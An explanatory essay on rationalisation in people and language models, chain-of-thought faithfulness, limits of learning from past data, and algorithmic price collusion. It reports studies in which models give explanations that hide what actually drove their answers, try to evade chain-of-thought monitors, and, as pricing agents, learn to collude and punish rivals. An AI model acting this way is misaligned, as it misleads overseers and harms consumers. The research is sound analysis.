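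Any action fits many possible beliefs, so something has to keep people from adopting absurd ones. Cushman proposes that rationalisation roughly follows Bayes' rule:

P(belief | action) ∝ P(action | belief) × P(belief)

The left side is how probable a belief is once the person has acted. It is proportional to how likely the action would be if the person held that belief, multiplied by how probable the belief was beforehand. Suppose a woman who knows nothing about snakes thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that they are dangerous. She also thinks she would recoil from one 90 per cent of the time if she believed them dangerous, and 10 per cent of the time if she believed them harmless. Then she recoils from a snake. The probability that snakes are dangerous is now

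(0.9 × 0.2) / (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8) = 0.18 / 0.26 ≈ 0.69

Cushman gives the example of a belief that snakes shoot crossbows, which would explain her recoil just as well. The probability of that belief was close to zero to begin with, so it remains close to zero. Computer scientists use a related inference, called inverse reinforcement learning, to infer someone's goal from their behaviour.

The calculation relies on the fiction that a belief caused the recoil. Its answer is only as reliable as the instinct. If the woman had recoiled from a harmless moth, she would have concluded from the same numbers that moths are probably dangerous. A manager who habitually passes over older applicants could likewise conclude that older people work badly. Cushman accepts that rationalisation sometimes misleads, and claims only that it is beneficial on average.

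### Whether people really adopt the reasons

Cushman's theory requires people's preferences to change, not only their descriptions of them. The traditional evidence comes from experiments in which people choose between two things they value about equally, such as a toaster and a radio, and afterwards rate the chosen one higher than before and the other lower. *Choice Blindness and Preference Change* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2013) describes a flaw that Keith Chen and Jane Risen found in this design. Ratings are imprecise, and someone who picks the radio probably preferred it slightly all along, so their second ratings will tend to favour it more even if the choice changed nothing. Chen and Risen asked people to rate paintings twice before choosing between them, and found the same shift in the ratings.

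The card trick avoids the problem because the experimenter decides which face people think they chose. Forty people chose between the faces in 15 pairs, three of which involved a switch, then chose again from the same pairs with no switches. They repeated their original choice in 93.3 per cent of the pairs they had explained without a switch, but in only 56.6 per cent of the switched pairs. When they later rated the faces one at a time on a ten-point scale, they rated the face they had originally chosen 1.2 points higher than the other if there had been no switch, and only 0.2 points higher if there had.

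When people had not noticed the switch, they returned to their original choice only 43.8 per cent of the time. That figure may exaggerate the effect, since people with a weak preference are probably less likely to notice a switch and more likely to change their minds anyway. The 56.6 per cent figure is safer because it includes every switched pair. However, Vogel and colleagues found no significant change in later choices when they switched only the faces. They did find a significant change when the cursor had misled people into rejecting the face they wanted, with the odds of choosing that face again falling by a factor of about 2.6.

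These experiments support the last step of Cushman's argument, that people adopt what they have made up, but they cannot show that doing so is useful. The wrong face came from a card trick, not from natural selection or past reward, so people could learn nothing from justifying it.

In a commentary published alongside Cushman's article, Audun Dahl and Talia Waltzer argued that the evidence for rationalisation has been exaggerated, and that it is rare and confined to choices between comparable options. The experiments did use comparable options. In the 2013 study, independent raters put the faces in each pair no more than 1.7 points apart on the ten-point scale, and the choice had no consequences. Such results do not show that a surgeon would defend an operation she had decided against.

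Kyle Stanford, Ashley Thomas and Barbara Sarnecka accepted that rationalisation is useful but disagreed about why. They argued that it can make people's beliefs less accurate, and that it mainly helps by making people predictable and so more attractive to cooperate with. For example, if someone ends up on the early shift by chance and decides that she is a morning person, her colleagues can plan around that, largely regardless of whether it is true.

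Walter Veit and colleagues, including the philosopher Daniel Dennett, broadly agreed with the phrase "useful fiction" but found it ambiguous, because Cushman had not made clear whether beliefs and desires are themselves fictions or how far the fiction is useful. Whether beliefs are fictions affects what counts as a true explanation. If a belief is just a convenient way of describing how someone behaves, there may be no hidden cause for that person to get wrong.

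In his reply, Cushman distinguished the rationalisation he meant from motivated reasoning, in which people defend a conclusion that suits them. He also agreed that the social benefits may be at least as important as the personal ones. This broadens his theory, but the more the benefit comes from being predictable, the less reason there is to expect the adopted beliefs to be true.

### When a language model explains itself

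A language model writes its chain of thought before its answer, but the reasoning can still be rationalisation if the model has settled on an answer before it starts to write. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) tested whether this happens in five small models from Google's Gemma 2 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 families. The models answered yes-or-no questions that required them to spot anachronisms, judge whether behaviour was acceptable, judge whether claims about sport were plausible, and solve short logic puzzles about the order of things.

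While a model processes text, it computes a long list of numbers at each step, known as its activations. Cox and colleagues recorded these at the last point before the reasoning began. They averaged them over the questions the model went on to answer "yes", did the same for "no", and subtracted one average from the other:

w = μ(yes) − μ(no)

For each new question, they measured how closely the model's activations pointed in the direction w and used this to predict the model's answer before it was written. They scored the predictions by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen "yes" question scores higher than a randomly chosen "no" question. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. In a separate test, they replaced the model's reasoning with three dots and counted how often the answer changed. The results below are for Gemma 2 9B, the largest of the five models.

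| Task | Correct without reasoning | Correct with reasoning | AUC before reasoning | Answers changed by removing the reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 87.4% | 87.8% | 0.999 | 2% |
| Acceptable behaviour | 89.8% | 88.6% | 0.996 | 0% |
| Sports claims | 77.8% | 89.0% | 0.956 | 52% |
| Logic puzzles | 65.4% | 89.6% | 0.878 | 20% |

In the first two tasks, the answer could be predicted almost perfectly in advance, and reasoning barely improved accuracy. Answers to the logic puzzles, where reasoning raised accuracy by 24 percentage points, were the hardest to predict. The AUC for logic ranged from 0.69 to 0.88 across the five models.

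A high AUC can mean that a model leans towards an answer early on, but the model may still need its reasoning to get there. In the sports row, the researchers could predict Gemma's answers well in advance, yet half of the answers they tested changed when they removed the reasoning. The written reasoning can also lead a model away from its early leaning. When Cox and colleagues replaced the reasoning with a version containing a planted error, the five models changed between 52 and 78 per cent of their correct answers about anachronisms.

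They then tried to change the answers by altering the model's activations. At every step of writing, they added a multiple of w to push the model towards "yes", or subtracted it to push towards "no". This flipped answers more often than an equally large push in an unrelated direction. In one case, a model that had correctly judged a claim about Lionel Messi changed its answer and wrote that Messi is a basketball player.

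Cox and colleagues had another language model sort the faulty reasoning by type. In a sample of 200 cases, 47 had a false premise and a conclusion that followed from it, like the Messi example. In 40, the premises were true but the conclusion did not follow. Another 108 had both faults, and some of that text was close to nonsense. The push therefore often damaged the reasoning in general, and less often produced a valid argument from an invented fact. On a second pass, the sorting model gave the same label 81.5 per cent of the time.

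The experiment has other limits. The researchers kept pushing while the model wrote its final answer, so part of the effect may have bypassed the reasoning. The experiment also doesn't show how often models invent premises when nobody interferes with them. The five models are small and date from 2024, before most developers used reinforcement learning to train models to reason at length. When the researchers tried the same methods on GPT-OSS 20B, an OpenAI model with that kind of training, they could predict its answers well only for anachronisms, and pushing hardly changed its answers. They suspect that such models make more of their decisions in the written reasoning.

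### Evidence from larger models

An explanation is faithful if it matches what produced the answer. Researchers outside a company usually can't read the activations of its leading models, so they mostly test faithfulness by changing the question. In *Reasoning models don't always say what they think*, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) added hints about the answer to test questions. When the reasoning models relied on a hint, the rate at which their chain of thought mentioned it was often below 20 per cent.

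Iván Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) found a similar fault without planting anything. In Cox and colleagues' account, Arcuschin's team asked models paired questions such as "Is X bigger than Y?" and "Is Y bigger than X?". The models systematically favoured "yes" or "no", and wrote reasoning that justified whichever answer they gave. A model that answers "yes" to both questions must have argued for a falsehood at least once, even if each answer looks sensible alone.

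*When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (Emmons et al., 2025), from Google DeepMind, is more encouraging. It focused on tasks too hard for a model to do without writing out its reasoning, and on these the models had difficulty hiding what they were doing from a monitor that read the text. This agrees with the logic puzzle results, where the answer depended most on the written reasoning and was hardest to predict before it. A written argument is probably better evidence about a hard calculation than about a quick judgement. All these tests used models that have since been replaced, so the percentages cannot be assumed to apply to current ones.

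In *Kernels of selfhood*, Steven Lehr and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model also adopts the views it has argued for. In people, acting against their own beliefs causes a discomfort called cognitive dissonance, which they often relieve by changing those beliefs. The researchers had OpenAI's GPT-4o write an essay for or against Vladimir Putin and then give its opinion of him. Its opinion shifted toward the essay's position, and it shifted much more when the researchers gave the model an apparent choice of which essay to write. Choice has the same kind of effect in people.

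The main result has a simpler explanation. GPT-4o was continuing a text that included the essay, and a model trained to continue text coherently can be expected to speak well of Putin after a page of praise, even if it has no discomfort to relieve. The effect of apparent choice is harder to explain this way, but the model's training text presumably contained many stories of people standing by their choices, and quite possibly accounts of dissonance experiments. Lehr and colleagues leave the mechanism open.

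### What becomes of a false reason

People keep the reasons they invent. Participants in the 2013 experiment still held theirs in the second round of choices, and Vogel and colleagues cite an experiment in which similar effects lasted at least a week. A model's false reason normally lasts as long as the session. It can last longer if the harness saves it, as with the game-playing agent that turned one failure into a standing rule, or if the developer later trains a model on the text.

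The reader of a model's false reason may be the person most likely to adopt it. Cushman points out that people interpret other people's behaviour much as they interpret their own. When they see someone avoid a food, they suppose that the person knows it is dangerous, and they adopt that belief. If a model rejects an insurance claim and writes that the damage is older than the policy, a claims handler might likewise start looking for old damage in other claims, even though the model may have responded to something else in the file.

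If Cushman is right, that need not be bad. Training shapes a model's outputs much as natural selection shapes an instinct, so the outputs may hold information that nobody has put into words. A reason that misdescribes the model could therefore still be true of insurance claims. But this depends on the model being right about those claims. The handler can't learn that from the explanation and has to compare the model's outputs with what actually happened.

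A model's explanation is easier to test than a person's. Suppose a model and a human assessor each refuse a claim and say it arrived too late. The insurer can give the model the same claim with an earlier date, in a new session, and repeat this 50 times to allow for random variation. If the model still refuses, lateness was not the only reason. The assessor will remember the claim and may guess that someone is testing her. To check her explanation, the insurer has to compare her decisions on many similar claims, no two exactly alike.

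Simply reading an explanation catches fewer faults. A careful reader can spot a false premise or a conclusion that does not follow, but cannot tell when a true and logical argument is given for a decision that was made for other reasons. The speaker's confidence does not help the reader tell, since people in the 2005 experiment sounded as sure about choices they had not made as about those they had.

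An insurer that wants to delegate such decisions therefore shouldn't accept a good explanation, from the model or the assessor, in place of a record of results. It can give an explanation more weight when the decider needed the reasoning to reach the answer. For a model, the insurer can estimate how much the reasoning was needed by comparing accuracy with and without the chain of thought, as in the table above. People's reliance on reasoning also varies by task. A pharmacist's written calculation of a dose is good evidence of how she arrived at it, while her account of why a job applicant seemed trustworthy is much weaker.

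Even an unfaithful explanation can help the person who receives it, whether or not people are owed explanations. If an insurer says a claim arrived late, the claimant can produce a receipt showing the right date. If the insurer then finds another reason to refuse, the claimant learns that the first reason may not have been the real one.

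## The Wright brothers and the limits of past data

People who invent a reason after acting may never find out that it is false. If they form a theory first and then act on it, the result can show them that they were wrong. Two management scholars, Felin and Holweg (2024), in *Theory Is All You Need*, argue that machines lack this ability and that people should therefore keep some decisions for themselves. Their argument has four steps:

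1. A machine-learning system predicts by extending patterns in past data, so its confidence in a claim follows the existing record.
2. People can believe something that the record does not yet support, work out what would have to cause what, and run trials that create new data.
3. When a decision concerns something new and deeply uncertain, the data that would settle it do not exist until someone creates them.
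4. People should therefore keep such decisions, though machines can take over many routine ones.

Felin and Holweg call the gap in the second step a data–belief asymmetry and argue that new knowledge depends on it. Psychologists usually treat such asymmetry as a fault, as when someone clings to a conspiracy theory.

They illustrate the first step by imagining a language model trained on everything published by 1633, when the Inquisition tried Galileo. Most of those texts put the Earth at the centre of the universe, so they expect the model to call Galileo deluded. They think it would sooner endorse astrology than Galileo's view, because the respected astronomer Tycho Brahe had defended astrology in print.

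Researchers in Zurich have since built something similar. Their Ranke-4B models each learned only from text written before a cut-off date, ranging from 1913 to 1946. In *Can AI Do Strategy?* (Chatterji, Csaszar and colleagues, 2026), a set of short essays from a debate, Felin claims that these models repeat the dominant beliefs of their period and cannot theorise beyond them. But he gives no test results, and a small model that only answers questions is weak evidence about a larger one that can run experiments.

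*Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) offers more support, citing experiments in which language models did much worse when they had to reason about unseen or hypothetical causes. It concludes that language models do not build causal models of the world. But the worse results don't show that they can't reason about such causes, and people also find unfamiliar causes harder.

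### The evidence before 1903

Felin and Holweg's main example is powered flight. In 1888, the scientist Joseph LeConte pointed out that no flying bird weighed more than 50 pounds, and that heavy fliers such as turkeys struggled to take off. He concluded that a machine carrying a person could never fly. The physicist Lord Kelvin wrote that he had "not the slightest molecule of faith" in aerial navigation. Otto Lilienthal, the German gliding pioneer, died after a crash in 1896. In October 1903, after Samuel Langley's piloted machine failed in public, the *New York Times* guessed that success would take between one million and ten million years.

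Felin and Holweg overstate their case when they say that nobody who weighed this evidence rationally should have believed in powered flight. Lilienthal had made about 2,000 glides before he died, and in 1896 Langley had flown an unpiloted, steam-powered model for more than half a mile. Neither had achieved powered flight with a person on board, but both had kept something heavier than air aloft. If a model had been trained on the writing of 1902, its training data would have included evidence both for and against powered flight.

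### How the Wrights divided the problem

Wilbur and Orville Wright, who made bicycles in Ohio, asked the Smithsonian Institution for records of earlier attempts at flight and studied why those attempts had failed. LeConte had looked at how much birds weighed, but the Wrights watched how birds moved their wings when they turned.

The Wright brothers treated lift, propulsion and steering as separate problems, so a crash no longer counted against the whole idea of flight. Lilienthal had steered by swinging his body, so his death in a glider crash was a reason to find better controls. His many earlier glides still suggested that wings could carry a person.

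Engineers of the time calculated lift with the formula

L = k × S × V² × C

Here L is the lift in pounds, S is the wing area in square feet, V is the airspeed in miles per hour, and C depends on the wing's shape and angle. The constant k converts speed into air pressure, and its usual value was 0.005. In a 20-mile-an-hour wind, a 300-square-foot wing with a C of 0.5 should lift 0.005 × 300 × 400 × 0.5 = 300 pounds.

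The brothers' 1901 glider lifted far less than the formula predicted. They estimated from their own measurements that k was about 0.0033, which reduces the lift in the example to 198 pounds. The brothers also built a wind tunnel and measured the lift of some 200 small model wings in it. Testing a bad design there took a few minutes and hurt nobody. They used the results to build a better glider, made hundreds of flights in it in 1902 to master the controls, and then added an engine and propellers. They made four powered flights on 17 December 1903, the longest lasting 59 seconds.

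Felin and Holweg write that the Wrights ignored the data of those who thought flight was impossible, but the brothers relied heavily on other past data. Karim Lakhani of Harvard Business School points out in the 2026 debate that they had 30 years of aviation research to build on. Even the correction to k was not wholly new, because Langley and others had already published lower values. A careful reader could have learned from the literature that the figure was in dispute, but the Wrights learned which value to trust from their own trials.

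### Conjecture and refutation

The philosopher Karl Popper gave a well-known account of this kind of learning. He argued that scientists guess at a theory, which he called a conjecture, and then try to refute it, rather than deriving it from observations. A single black swan refutes the theory that all swans are white, which no number of white swans can prove. Popper thought that all living things learn by trial and error, but that scientists look for their errors on purpose. They can reject a bad theory without risking their lives on it, as the Wrights did when they tested a bad wing in a wind tunnel.

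On Popper's account, the failures before 1903 refuted particular machines but not the Wrights' general belief that a heavier-than-air machine could carry a person under its own power. No number of crashes could refute that belief, because the next design might work. A single flight, however, would refute the claim that such a machine was impossible.

A belief that no failure can refute would also suit a crank. The Wrights did better because they broke their belief in flight into smaller claims that a test could refute, such as how much a given wing would lift at a given angle. Felin and Holweg likewise think the brothers' most important step was working out which specific problems they had to solve. In their account, the brothers acted because they believed in flight, and they used causal reasoning to decide what to try. The second step of the argument therefore involves both having an unlikely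 idea and testing it, and a machine might be able to do only one of these.

### Learning from text and learning from experience

David Silver and Richard Sutton, leading researchers in reinforcement learning, share some of Felin and Holweg's doubts. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they argue that human data cannot contain discoveries people have not yet made. In an example similar to the 1633 one, they suggest that a system trained on human reasoning from 5,000 years ago might explain a physical problem as the work of spirits.

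They draw the opposite practical conclusion, that systems should act in the world, observe the results and learn from them, instead of leaving discovery to people. One of their examples is AlphaProof, a mathematics system from Google DeepMind. It began with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people, then generated about 100 million more by reinforcement learning, using a program that checks proofs. If they are right, the limit in Felin and Holweg's first step applies only to machines that learn from a fixed record. *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning* (2026) notes that Felin and Holweg leave open whether human thought is a kind of computation. They also accept that future AI might reproduce the abilities they describe.

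Silver and Sutton are promoting a method they have spent their careers on. It has worked best where a computer can score each attempt, and it has not yet been shown to work as well where results are slow or disputed.

*A Review of “Theory Is All You Need” by Felin and Holwig*, posted on a personal website in 2024, makes a similar argument. It accepts that a model unable to act on its surroundings cannot discover anything new about them, but argues that an experiment is a sequence of actions, which a model could learn to predict as it predicts words. The review also shows that a language model can take up contrarian beliefs. When told to play a creative scientist, Claude 3 Sonnet argued that an ordinary table might be conscious. This example is a weak reply to Felin and Holweg, because anyone can produce an unlikely claim, but it is hard to choose one worth testing.

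### People who defied the evidence and were wrong

Felin and Holweg admit that they chose flight "opportunistically", as a case where the unlikely belief proved correct. Suppose 1,000 inventors each pursue an idea that experts call impossible, and five of them are right. Someone who studies only those five will conclude that defying the evidence works, although the other 995 wasted their money. Strength of conviction does not distinguish the two groups, since most of the 995 were presumably convinced too. Felin and Holweg concede that it is hard to tell in advance which beliefs are deluded and which are ahead of their time.

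Long odds do not always make a trial foolish, though. If a test costs $1,000 and success would be worth $1 million, a chance of five in 1,000 gives an expected gain of

0.005 × $1,000,000 − $1,000 = $4,000

The Wrights are usually said to have spent about $1,000 of their own money, while Langley had $50,000 from the War Department, but the Wrights could still afford to be wrong many times.

This arithmetic weakens the step from Felin and Holweg's first premise to their conclusion. They measure the strength of a belief by a person's willingness to act on it, but an inventor can think an idea will probably fail and still find it worth testing. Reinforcement learning systems also routinely explore, which means they try actions that do not currently look best in order to learn more about them. A system whose beliefs follow the evidence can therefore still seek new evidence, if it can run trials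 and has some measure of success.

### Machines that test their own guesses

Machines had begun to do this well before Felin and Holweg wrote. *The Automation of Science* (Ross King and colleagues, 2009) describes a laboratory robot named Adam that proposed which yeast genes were responsible for certain enzymes and then ran experiments to test its proposals. The researchers confirmed its conclusions by hand. But people had chosen the question and supplied the description of yeast metabolism that Adam reasoned from. Felin and Holweg likewise say that in AI-assisted science generally, people still decide what to look for.

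Mathematics provides stronger examples, though some have been checked more thoroughly than others. In January 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Aristotle, a system from the company Harmonic, produced a proof for problem 728 on a list of questions left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, so a logical error is very unlikely. Lean cannot check whether the formal statement matches the question Erdős meant to ask, or whether the result is new. The mathematician Terence Tao judged that AI had solved the problem more or less on its own, after some feedback on a first attempt. He added that people had to reconstruct what Erdős probably meant, and that they had found similar results with similar proofs in the literature.

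The following month, a group of mathematicians released First Proof, ten research questions whose answers they had not published. OpenAI at first thought six of its model's proofs were probably correct, but it withdrew one after mathematicians examined it. Checking these proofs depended on expert readers, who can miss a mistake and may need months to go through a long argument.

Claims that an AI has found something new also need checking. In October 2025, an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists them, explained that the model had found existing solutions in papers he had not known about. Finding them was useful, but it was a search of past data.

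The proof of problem 728 is good evidence against the claim that language models can only restate what they have read. It is weaker evidence about flight or business. A proof checker is even cheaper to use than a wind tunnel, and it settles whether a proof is correct. Nobody has an equivalent test for whether customers might want a product in five years.

### Choosing ideas and producing them

Felin also claims that a language model's output about the future is useful only as a summary of how people talk about it. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde, 2026) tested a claim like this on 30 technology projects that were raising money on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter. All 30 had launched after the models' training data ended, and nobody yet knew how much they would raise. The models compared every pair of projects, and the researchers later checked the resulting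 rankings against the sums raised.

The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, put about 79 per cent of the pairs in the right order. The best human forecaster, from a group of 346 managers and three investors with business degrees, got roughly 60 per cent right. Thirty projects is a small sample, and the researchers identified the best model only after seeing the results, but several other leading models also did better than every person.

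But the models were choosing among ideas that people had already produced, and how much a campaign raises may depend on features it shares with earlier campaigns. Felin cites a study by Bonelli (2025), which found that venture capitalists who adopted machine-learning tools shifted towards companies resembling past successes and became less likely to back the unusual ones that occasionally succeed on a huge scale. A tool can therefore rank most proposals well but often miss the rare ones that matter most.

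In *Training novices to think, or giving them LLMs?*, published in August 2026, Asirvatham, Betti and colleagues studied how people produce ideas. They gave 1,053 first-year university students 45 minutes in class to work on a real business problem, which was how their university's merchandise shop could reach more former students. Each student wrote a recommendation of up to 180 words. Some classes first played a short game that taught causal reasoning, which meant explaining why one thing leads to another and saying what would prove the explanation wrong. Some had ChatGPT, running the older model GPT-4o. Others had both the game and ChatGPT, or neither.

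Twenty master's students scored the answers from 1 to 5, and three of them marked each answer. The table shows the effect of each form of help on its own. Effects in standard deviations (SD) are relative to how much the students' answers varied.

| Outcome | Causal training | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Quality score (2.09 with neither) | Slightly lower | +0.86 points |
| Explaining why an idea would work | About +0.55 SD | No clear effect |
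| Saying what would prove it wrong | About +0.85 SD | No clear effect |
| Number of ideas | Small increase | More than +0.5 SD |
| Difference from other students' ideas | Clear increase | No clear effect |

Students who had both the training and ChatGPT scored about as well as those with ChatGPT alone, and their ideas kept the extra variety that came with the training. ChatGPT's benefit went beyond better writing, since a gain of 0.36 points remained after Asirvatham and colleagues adjusted for the answers' reasoning, ideas and writing style.

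Answers that differed more from the rest received lower marks, as did those that explained mechanisms or said what would prove them wrong. Standard marketing advice, which GPT-4o had presumably seen often in training, scored well under the rubric. Someone judging flying machines by the expert opinion of 1901 would likewise have rejected the Wrights' work. But the unusual answers may have been bad. Nobody tried any of the recommendations in the shop, so the experiment measured variety without showing whether it was useful.

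The researchers assigned only three or four whole classes to each condition, so differences between classes could have affected the results. Four of the twelve authors had worked for OpenAI as staff or as a contractor, though the finding that ChatGPT did not make ideas more diverse is not favorable to its product.

### Which decisions the argument covers

The introduction to the journal issue containing the 2026 debate, also titled *Can AI Do Strategy?*, sorts business decisions by the kind of causal question they raise. The table shows how far past data can answer each of the introduction's four questions.

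| Question | Example | Where an answer can come from |
|---|---|---|
| What will happen if things continue as they are? | How much stock to order | Past data, while conditions stay similar |
| What will a familiar action do? | Whether to offer more discount coupons | Careful comparisons in past data, or a new trial |
| What would an untried action do? | Whether to enter a country with different regulations | Other firms' experience, if their situation is comparable |
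| What would make something new possible? | How to build a product that does not exist yet | Trials that nobody has run |

Felin and Holweg's argument doesn't apply to stock orders, and they say that prediction works well for routine decisions. It applies only weakly to coupons. A correlation between coupon use and spending in old sales data can mislead, because customers who use coupons may have been keen shoppers anyway. But a program can create new data by sending coupons to a random half of customers and comparing the two groups, without anyone having to go against the existing evidence.

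The argument is stronger for an untried market, and strongest for a product that does not exist yet. Even then, it supports only the need for trials, not the need for a person to choose them. A company could reasonably let a system propose and test new designs in a simulator if the simulator is accurate and failures do little harm. The company has much less reason to let a system commit the whole firm to an untested product, because there is no record of how well the system makes such choices. A confident founder may have no such record either, so the lack of data is a reason for a smaller first trial whether a person or a system decides.

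The most practical risk is in sorting proposals. If a company lets a model reject unusual ideas before anyone reads them, it will never learn which ones would have worked. It can reduce this risk by setting aside a small budget for proposals that the model ranks low but that come with a clear theory and a cheap test. The results would also show how often the model is wrong about such proposals.

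## Giving a machine a goal in pricing and in a dice game

A system that learns from its own trials needs a measure of success, and the person who sets it may leave out something a human worker would take for granted. A shop owner who tells a new manager to maximise profit seldom adds that the manager must not fix prices with the shop across the road, because most managers already know that. A simple pricing program lacks that rule unless someone builds it in. Economists have tested such programs in simulated markets, with profit as the only goal. In separate experiments, people who could earn money by lying about dice rolls could let a machine do the reporting, in some cases just by setting a dial.

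### Updating one number at a time

Q-learning is a form of reinforcement learning that keeps a table with a row for each situation and a column for each action. Each entry, Q, estimates the total reward from taking that action in that situation and choosing well afterwards. After every action, the program changes one entry:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) × Q(s, a) + α × [r + δ × max Q(s′, a′)]

Here, s is the situation, a is the action, r is the reward, and s′ is the next situation. The term max Q(s′, a′) is the highest entry in the row for s′. The learning rate α works as it did in the café example, and the discount factor δ sets how much later rewards count. When δ is zero, the formula becomes the café rule.

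In the market Werner (2025) uses in *Algorithmic and Human Collusion*, two firms sell the same product, which costs nothing to make, to 60 simulated customers. Each round, every customer buys one unit from the cheaper firm, as long as its price is no higher than 4. If both firms charge 4, they split the customers equally and earn 30 × 4 = 120 each. If one firm drops its price to 3, it sells to all 60 customers and earns 180. Repeated undercutting can bring the price down to 1, where any further cut would leave no profit.

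Suppose the rival answers a price cut by charging 1, and goes back to 4 once both firms have charged 1. With δ at 0.95, earning 120 in every round is worth 120 / (1 − 0.95) = 2,400. A firm that has just undercut its rival can expect 30 in the next round and 120 in each round after that, which is worth 30 + 0.95 × 2,400 = 2,310. Now suppose a program with a learning rate of 0.1 wrongly values undercutting at 2,500. It cuts its price to 3, earns 180 and updates the entry:

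0.9 × 2,500 + 0.1 × (180 + 0.95 × 2,310) = 2,487.45

The entry falls because the cut led to a worse situation, even though it earned 60 more than usual. Undercutting still ranks above keeping the price at 4, so the program will do it again. If the other numbers stay the same, it takes 16 such updates for the entry to drop below 2,400, after which charging 4 ranks higher. The formula has no term for the rival or for an agreement with it.

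### Two programs and one goal

In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) let two Q-learning programs set prices against each other in a slightly more realistic market, where some customers stay with the more expensive product. Each program had 15 prices to choose from and based its choice only on the two prices from the previous round. Each program's table therefore covered 15 × 15 = 225 situations and had 3,375 entries, one for each price in each situation. The programs chose at random at first, then did so less and less often. They could not communicate and had no instructions to cooperate.

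The researchers measured the result by the profit gain:

Δ = (π − πN) / (πM − πN)

In this formula, π is the average profit per firm once the programs have settled. πN is the competitive profit, which each firm earns when both set their best price for a single round, and πM is the profit per firm when both price like a monopoly. If the competitive profit is 20 and the monopoly profit is 30, firms that earn 28 have a profit gain of 8/10, or 80 per cent. Calvano and colleagues tried 10,000 combinations of learning rate and exploration rate, and the average profit gain ranged from 70 to 90 per cent.

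High prices alone don't prove collusion. A program may charge too much because its training never led it to a more profitable lower price. For economists, collusion means keeping prices high by rewarding other firms for high prices and punishing them for cuts. To test for this, Calvano and colleagues forced one trained program to cut its price for a single round and recorded how the other responded. When both had been charging 1.78, the other program cut its price by about 13 per cent in the next round. Prices usually returned to their old level within five to seven rounds, and the program forced to cut first lost 3 to 4 per cent of its discounted profit. More than 95 per cent of such forced cuts were unprofitable.

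Two other results support this reading. In about half of the runs the researchers studied most closely, neither program could have earned more by changing how it played against the other, and the average shortfall over all the runs was only 0.2 per cent. When the researchers lowered δ to 0.35, so that later losses hardly counted, the profit gain fell from about 85 per cent to 16 per cent. Prices should fall under that change if the prospect of punishment had been keeping them high.

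Collusion weakened as the market became more complicated, but it did not disappear. The profit gain was 64 per cent with three firms, 56 per cent with four, and a little under 60 per cent when one firm entered and left at random. In that last market, the punishments were mild enough that many price cuts were profitable.

### People in the same market

These results would not show a difference between machines and people if people given the same goal did the same thing. Werner tested this by having people play his pricing game for money, in groups of two or three who could not communicate. Each person played three games, of 25, 17 and 11 rounds, with new opponents each time. The table shows the average market price, where 1 is the competitive price and 4 is the monopoly price.

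| Who set the prices | Two firms | Three firms |
|---|---|---|
| People, first game | 2.14 | 1.57 |
| People, second game | 2.75 | 1.95 |
| People, third game | 2.84 | 2.40 |
| Q-learning programs after training | 3.97 | 2.26 |

People also learned to keep prices up without communicating, within 53 rounds. The programs had a clear advantage only with two firms. With three firms, the programs did better than beginners but not better than people who had already played twice.

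The comparison somewhat favors the programs, because Werner used the learning settings that had produced the best-performing program, as a firm choosing software might. He reports similar results with other settings, but across all the settings he tried, 53 per cent of the strategies in three-firm markets charged the competitive price.

His best program followed the rule in the worked example. It charged 4 while everyone else did, dropped to 1 after any other combination of prices, and returned to 4 once everyone had charged 1. When one person played against it, the average price was 2.61, not significantly different from the 2.48 for two people. When it joined two people, the price was only 1.32, compared with 1.86 for three people, although that difference could be chance. The price was probably lower because all three firms had to charge 1 in the same round before the program went back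 to 4, and two people who don't know the rule will seldom do that.

A firm also has to decide whether to use such a program. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025) gave people in a laboratory the option of using an algorithm that had already learned to collude. Prices were lower than when people had to set every price themselves. Studies in which every firm uses a program may therefore overstate the risk in markets where only some do.

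Q-learning programs do not generally cooperate more than people. *Algorithmic Cooperation* (Kasberger, Martin and colleagues, 2026) compared the two in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do badly if both betray. The programs tended to cooperate less than people, especially when cooperating was risky. How a program pursues a goal like profit depends a great deal on the game it is in.

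### Whether it could happen in a real market

The most obvious objection to the simulations is how long they took. At mid-range settings, Calvano's programs needed an average of 850,000 rounds to settle down. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) compares this with German petrol stations, which change their prices about once an hour. At that rate, a million rounds would take 114 years.

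Firms could train their programs in a simulator first, where training takes seconds. But the programs learn to coordinate with a particular partner. When Calvano and colleagues paired trained programs with new partners, the profit gain fell from 85 per cent to about 20 per cent. It then rose almost to its old level in less than a tenth of the original time. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) cites another experiment in which collusion broke down when programs moved from the training environment to the market. Better algorithms may need less time to learn. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* describes a more advanced class that learned to collude much faster, though only in some runs.

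Another objection is that the result applies to Q-learning, not to pricing software in general. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) cites work in which Q-learning programs that kept exploring enough did not collude, and finds no evidence that Q-learning is widespread in pricing. Werner has some evidence that firms use similar methods. Researchers at the Chinese retailer Alibaba have described a pricing system based on a form of Q-learning, and vendors describe 27 per cent of the pricing tools sold to merchants on sites such as Amazon as self-learning. These are the vendors' own claims, so the true share could be lower.

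Language models weaken both objections, because they start with a good deal of knowledge about pricing and don't have to fill in a table. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024), agents running on OpenAI's GPT-4 set prices in simulated markets. They soon reached prices above the competitive level without being told to collude, and small changes in the wording of their instructions changed how high the prices went. GPT-4 is several generations old, so the size of the effect may be different now. But a manager who writes instructions for such an agent may be setting the degree of competition without knowing it.

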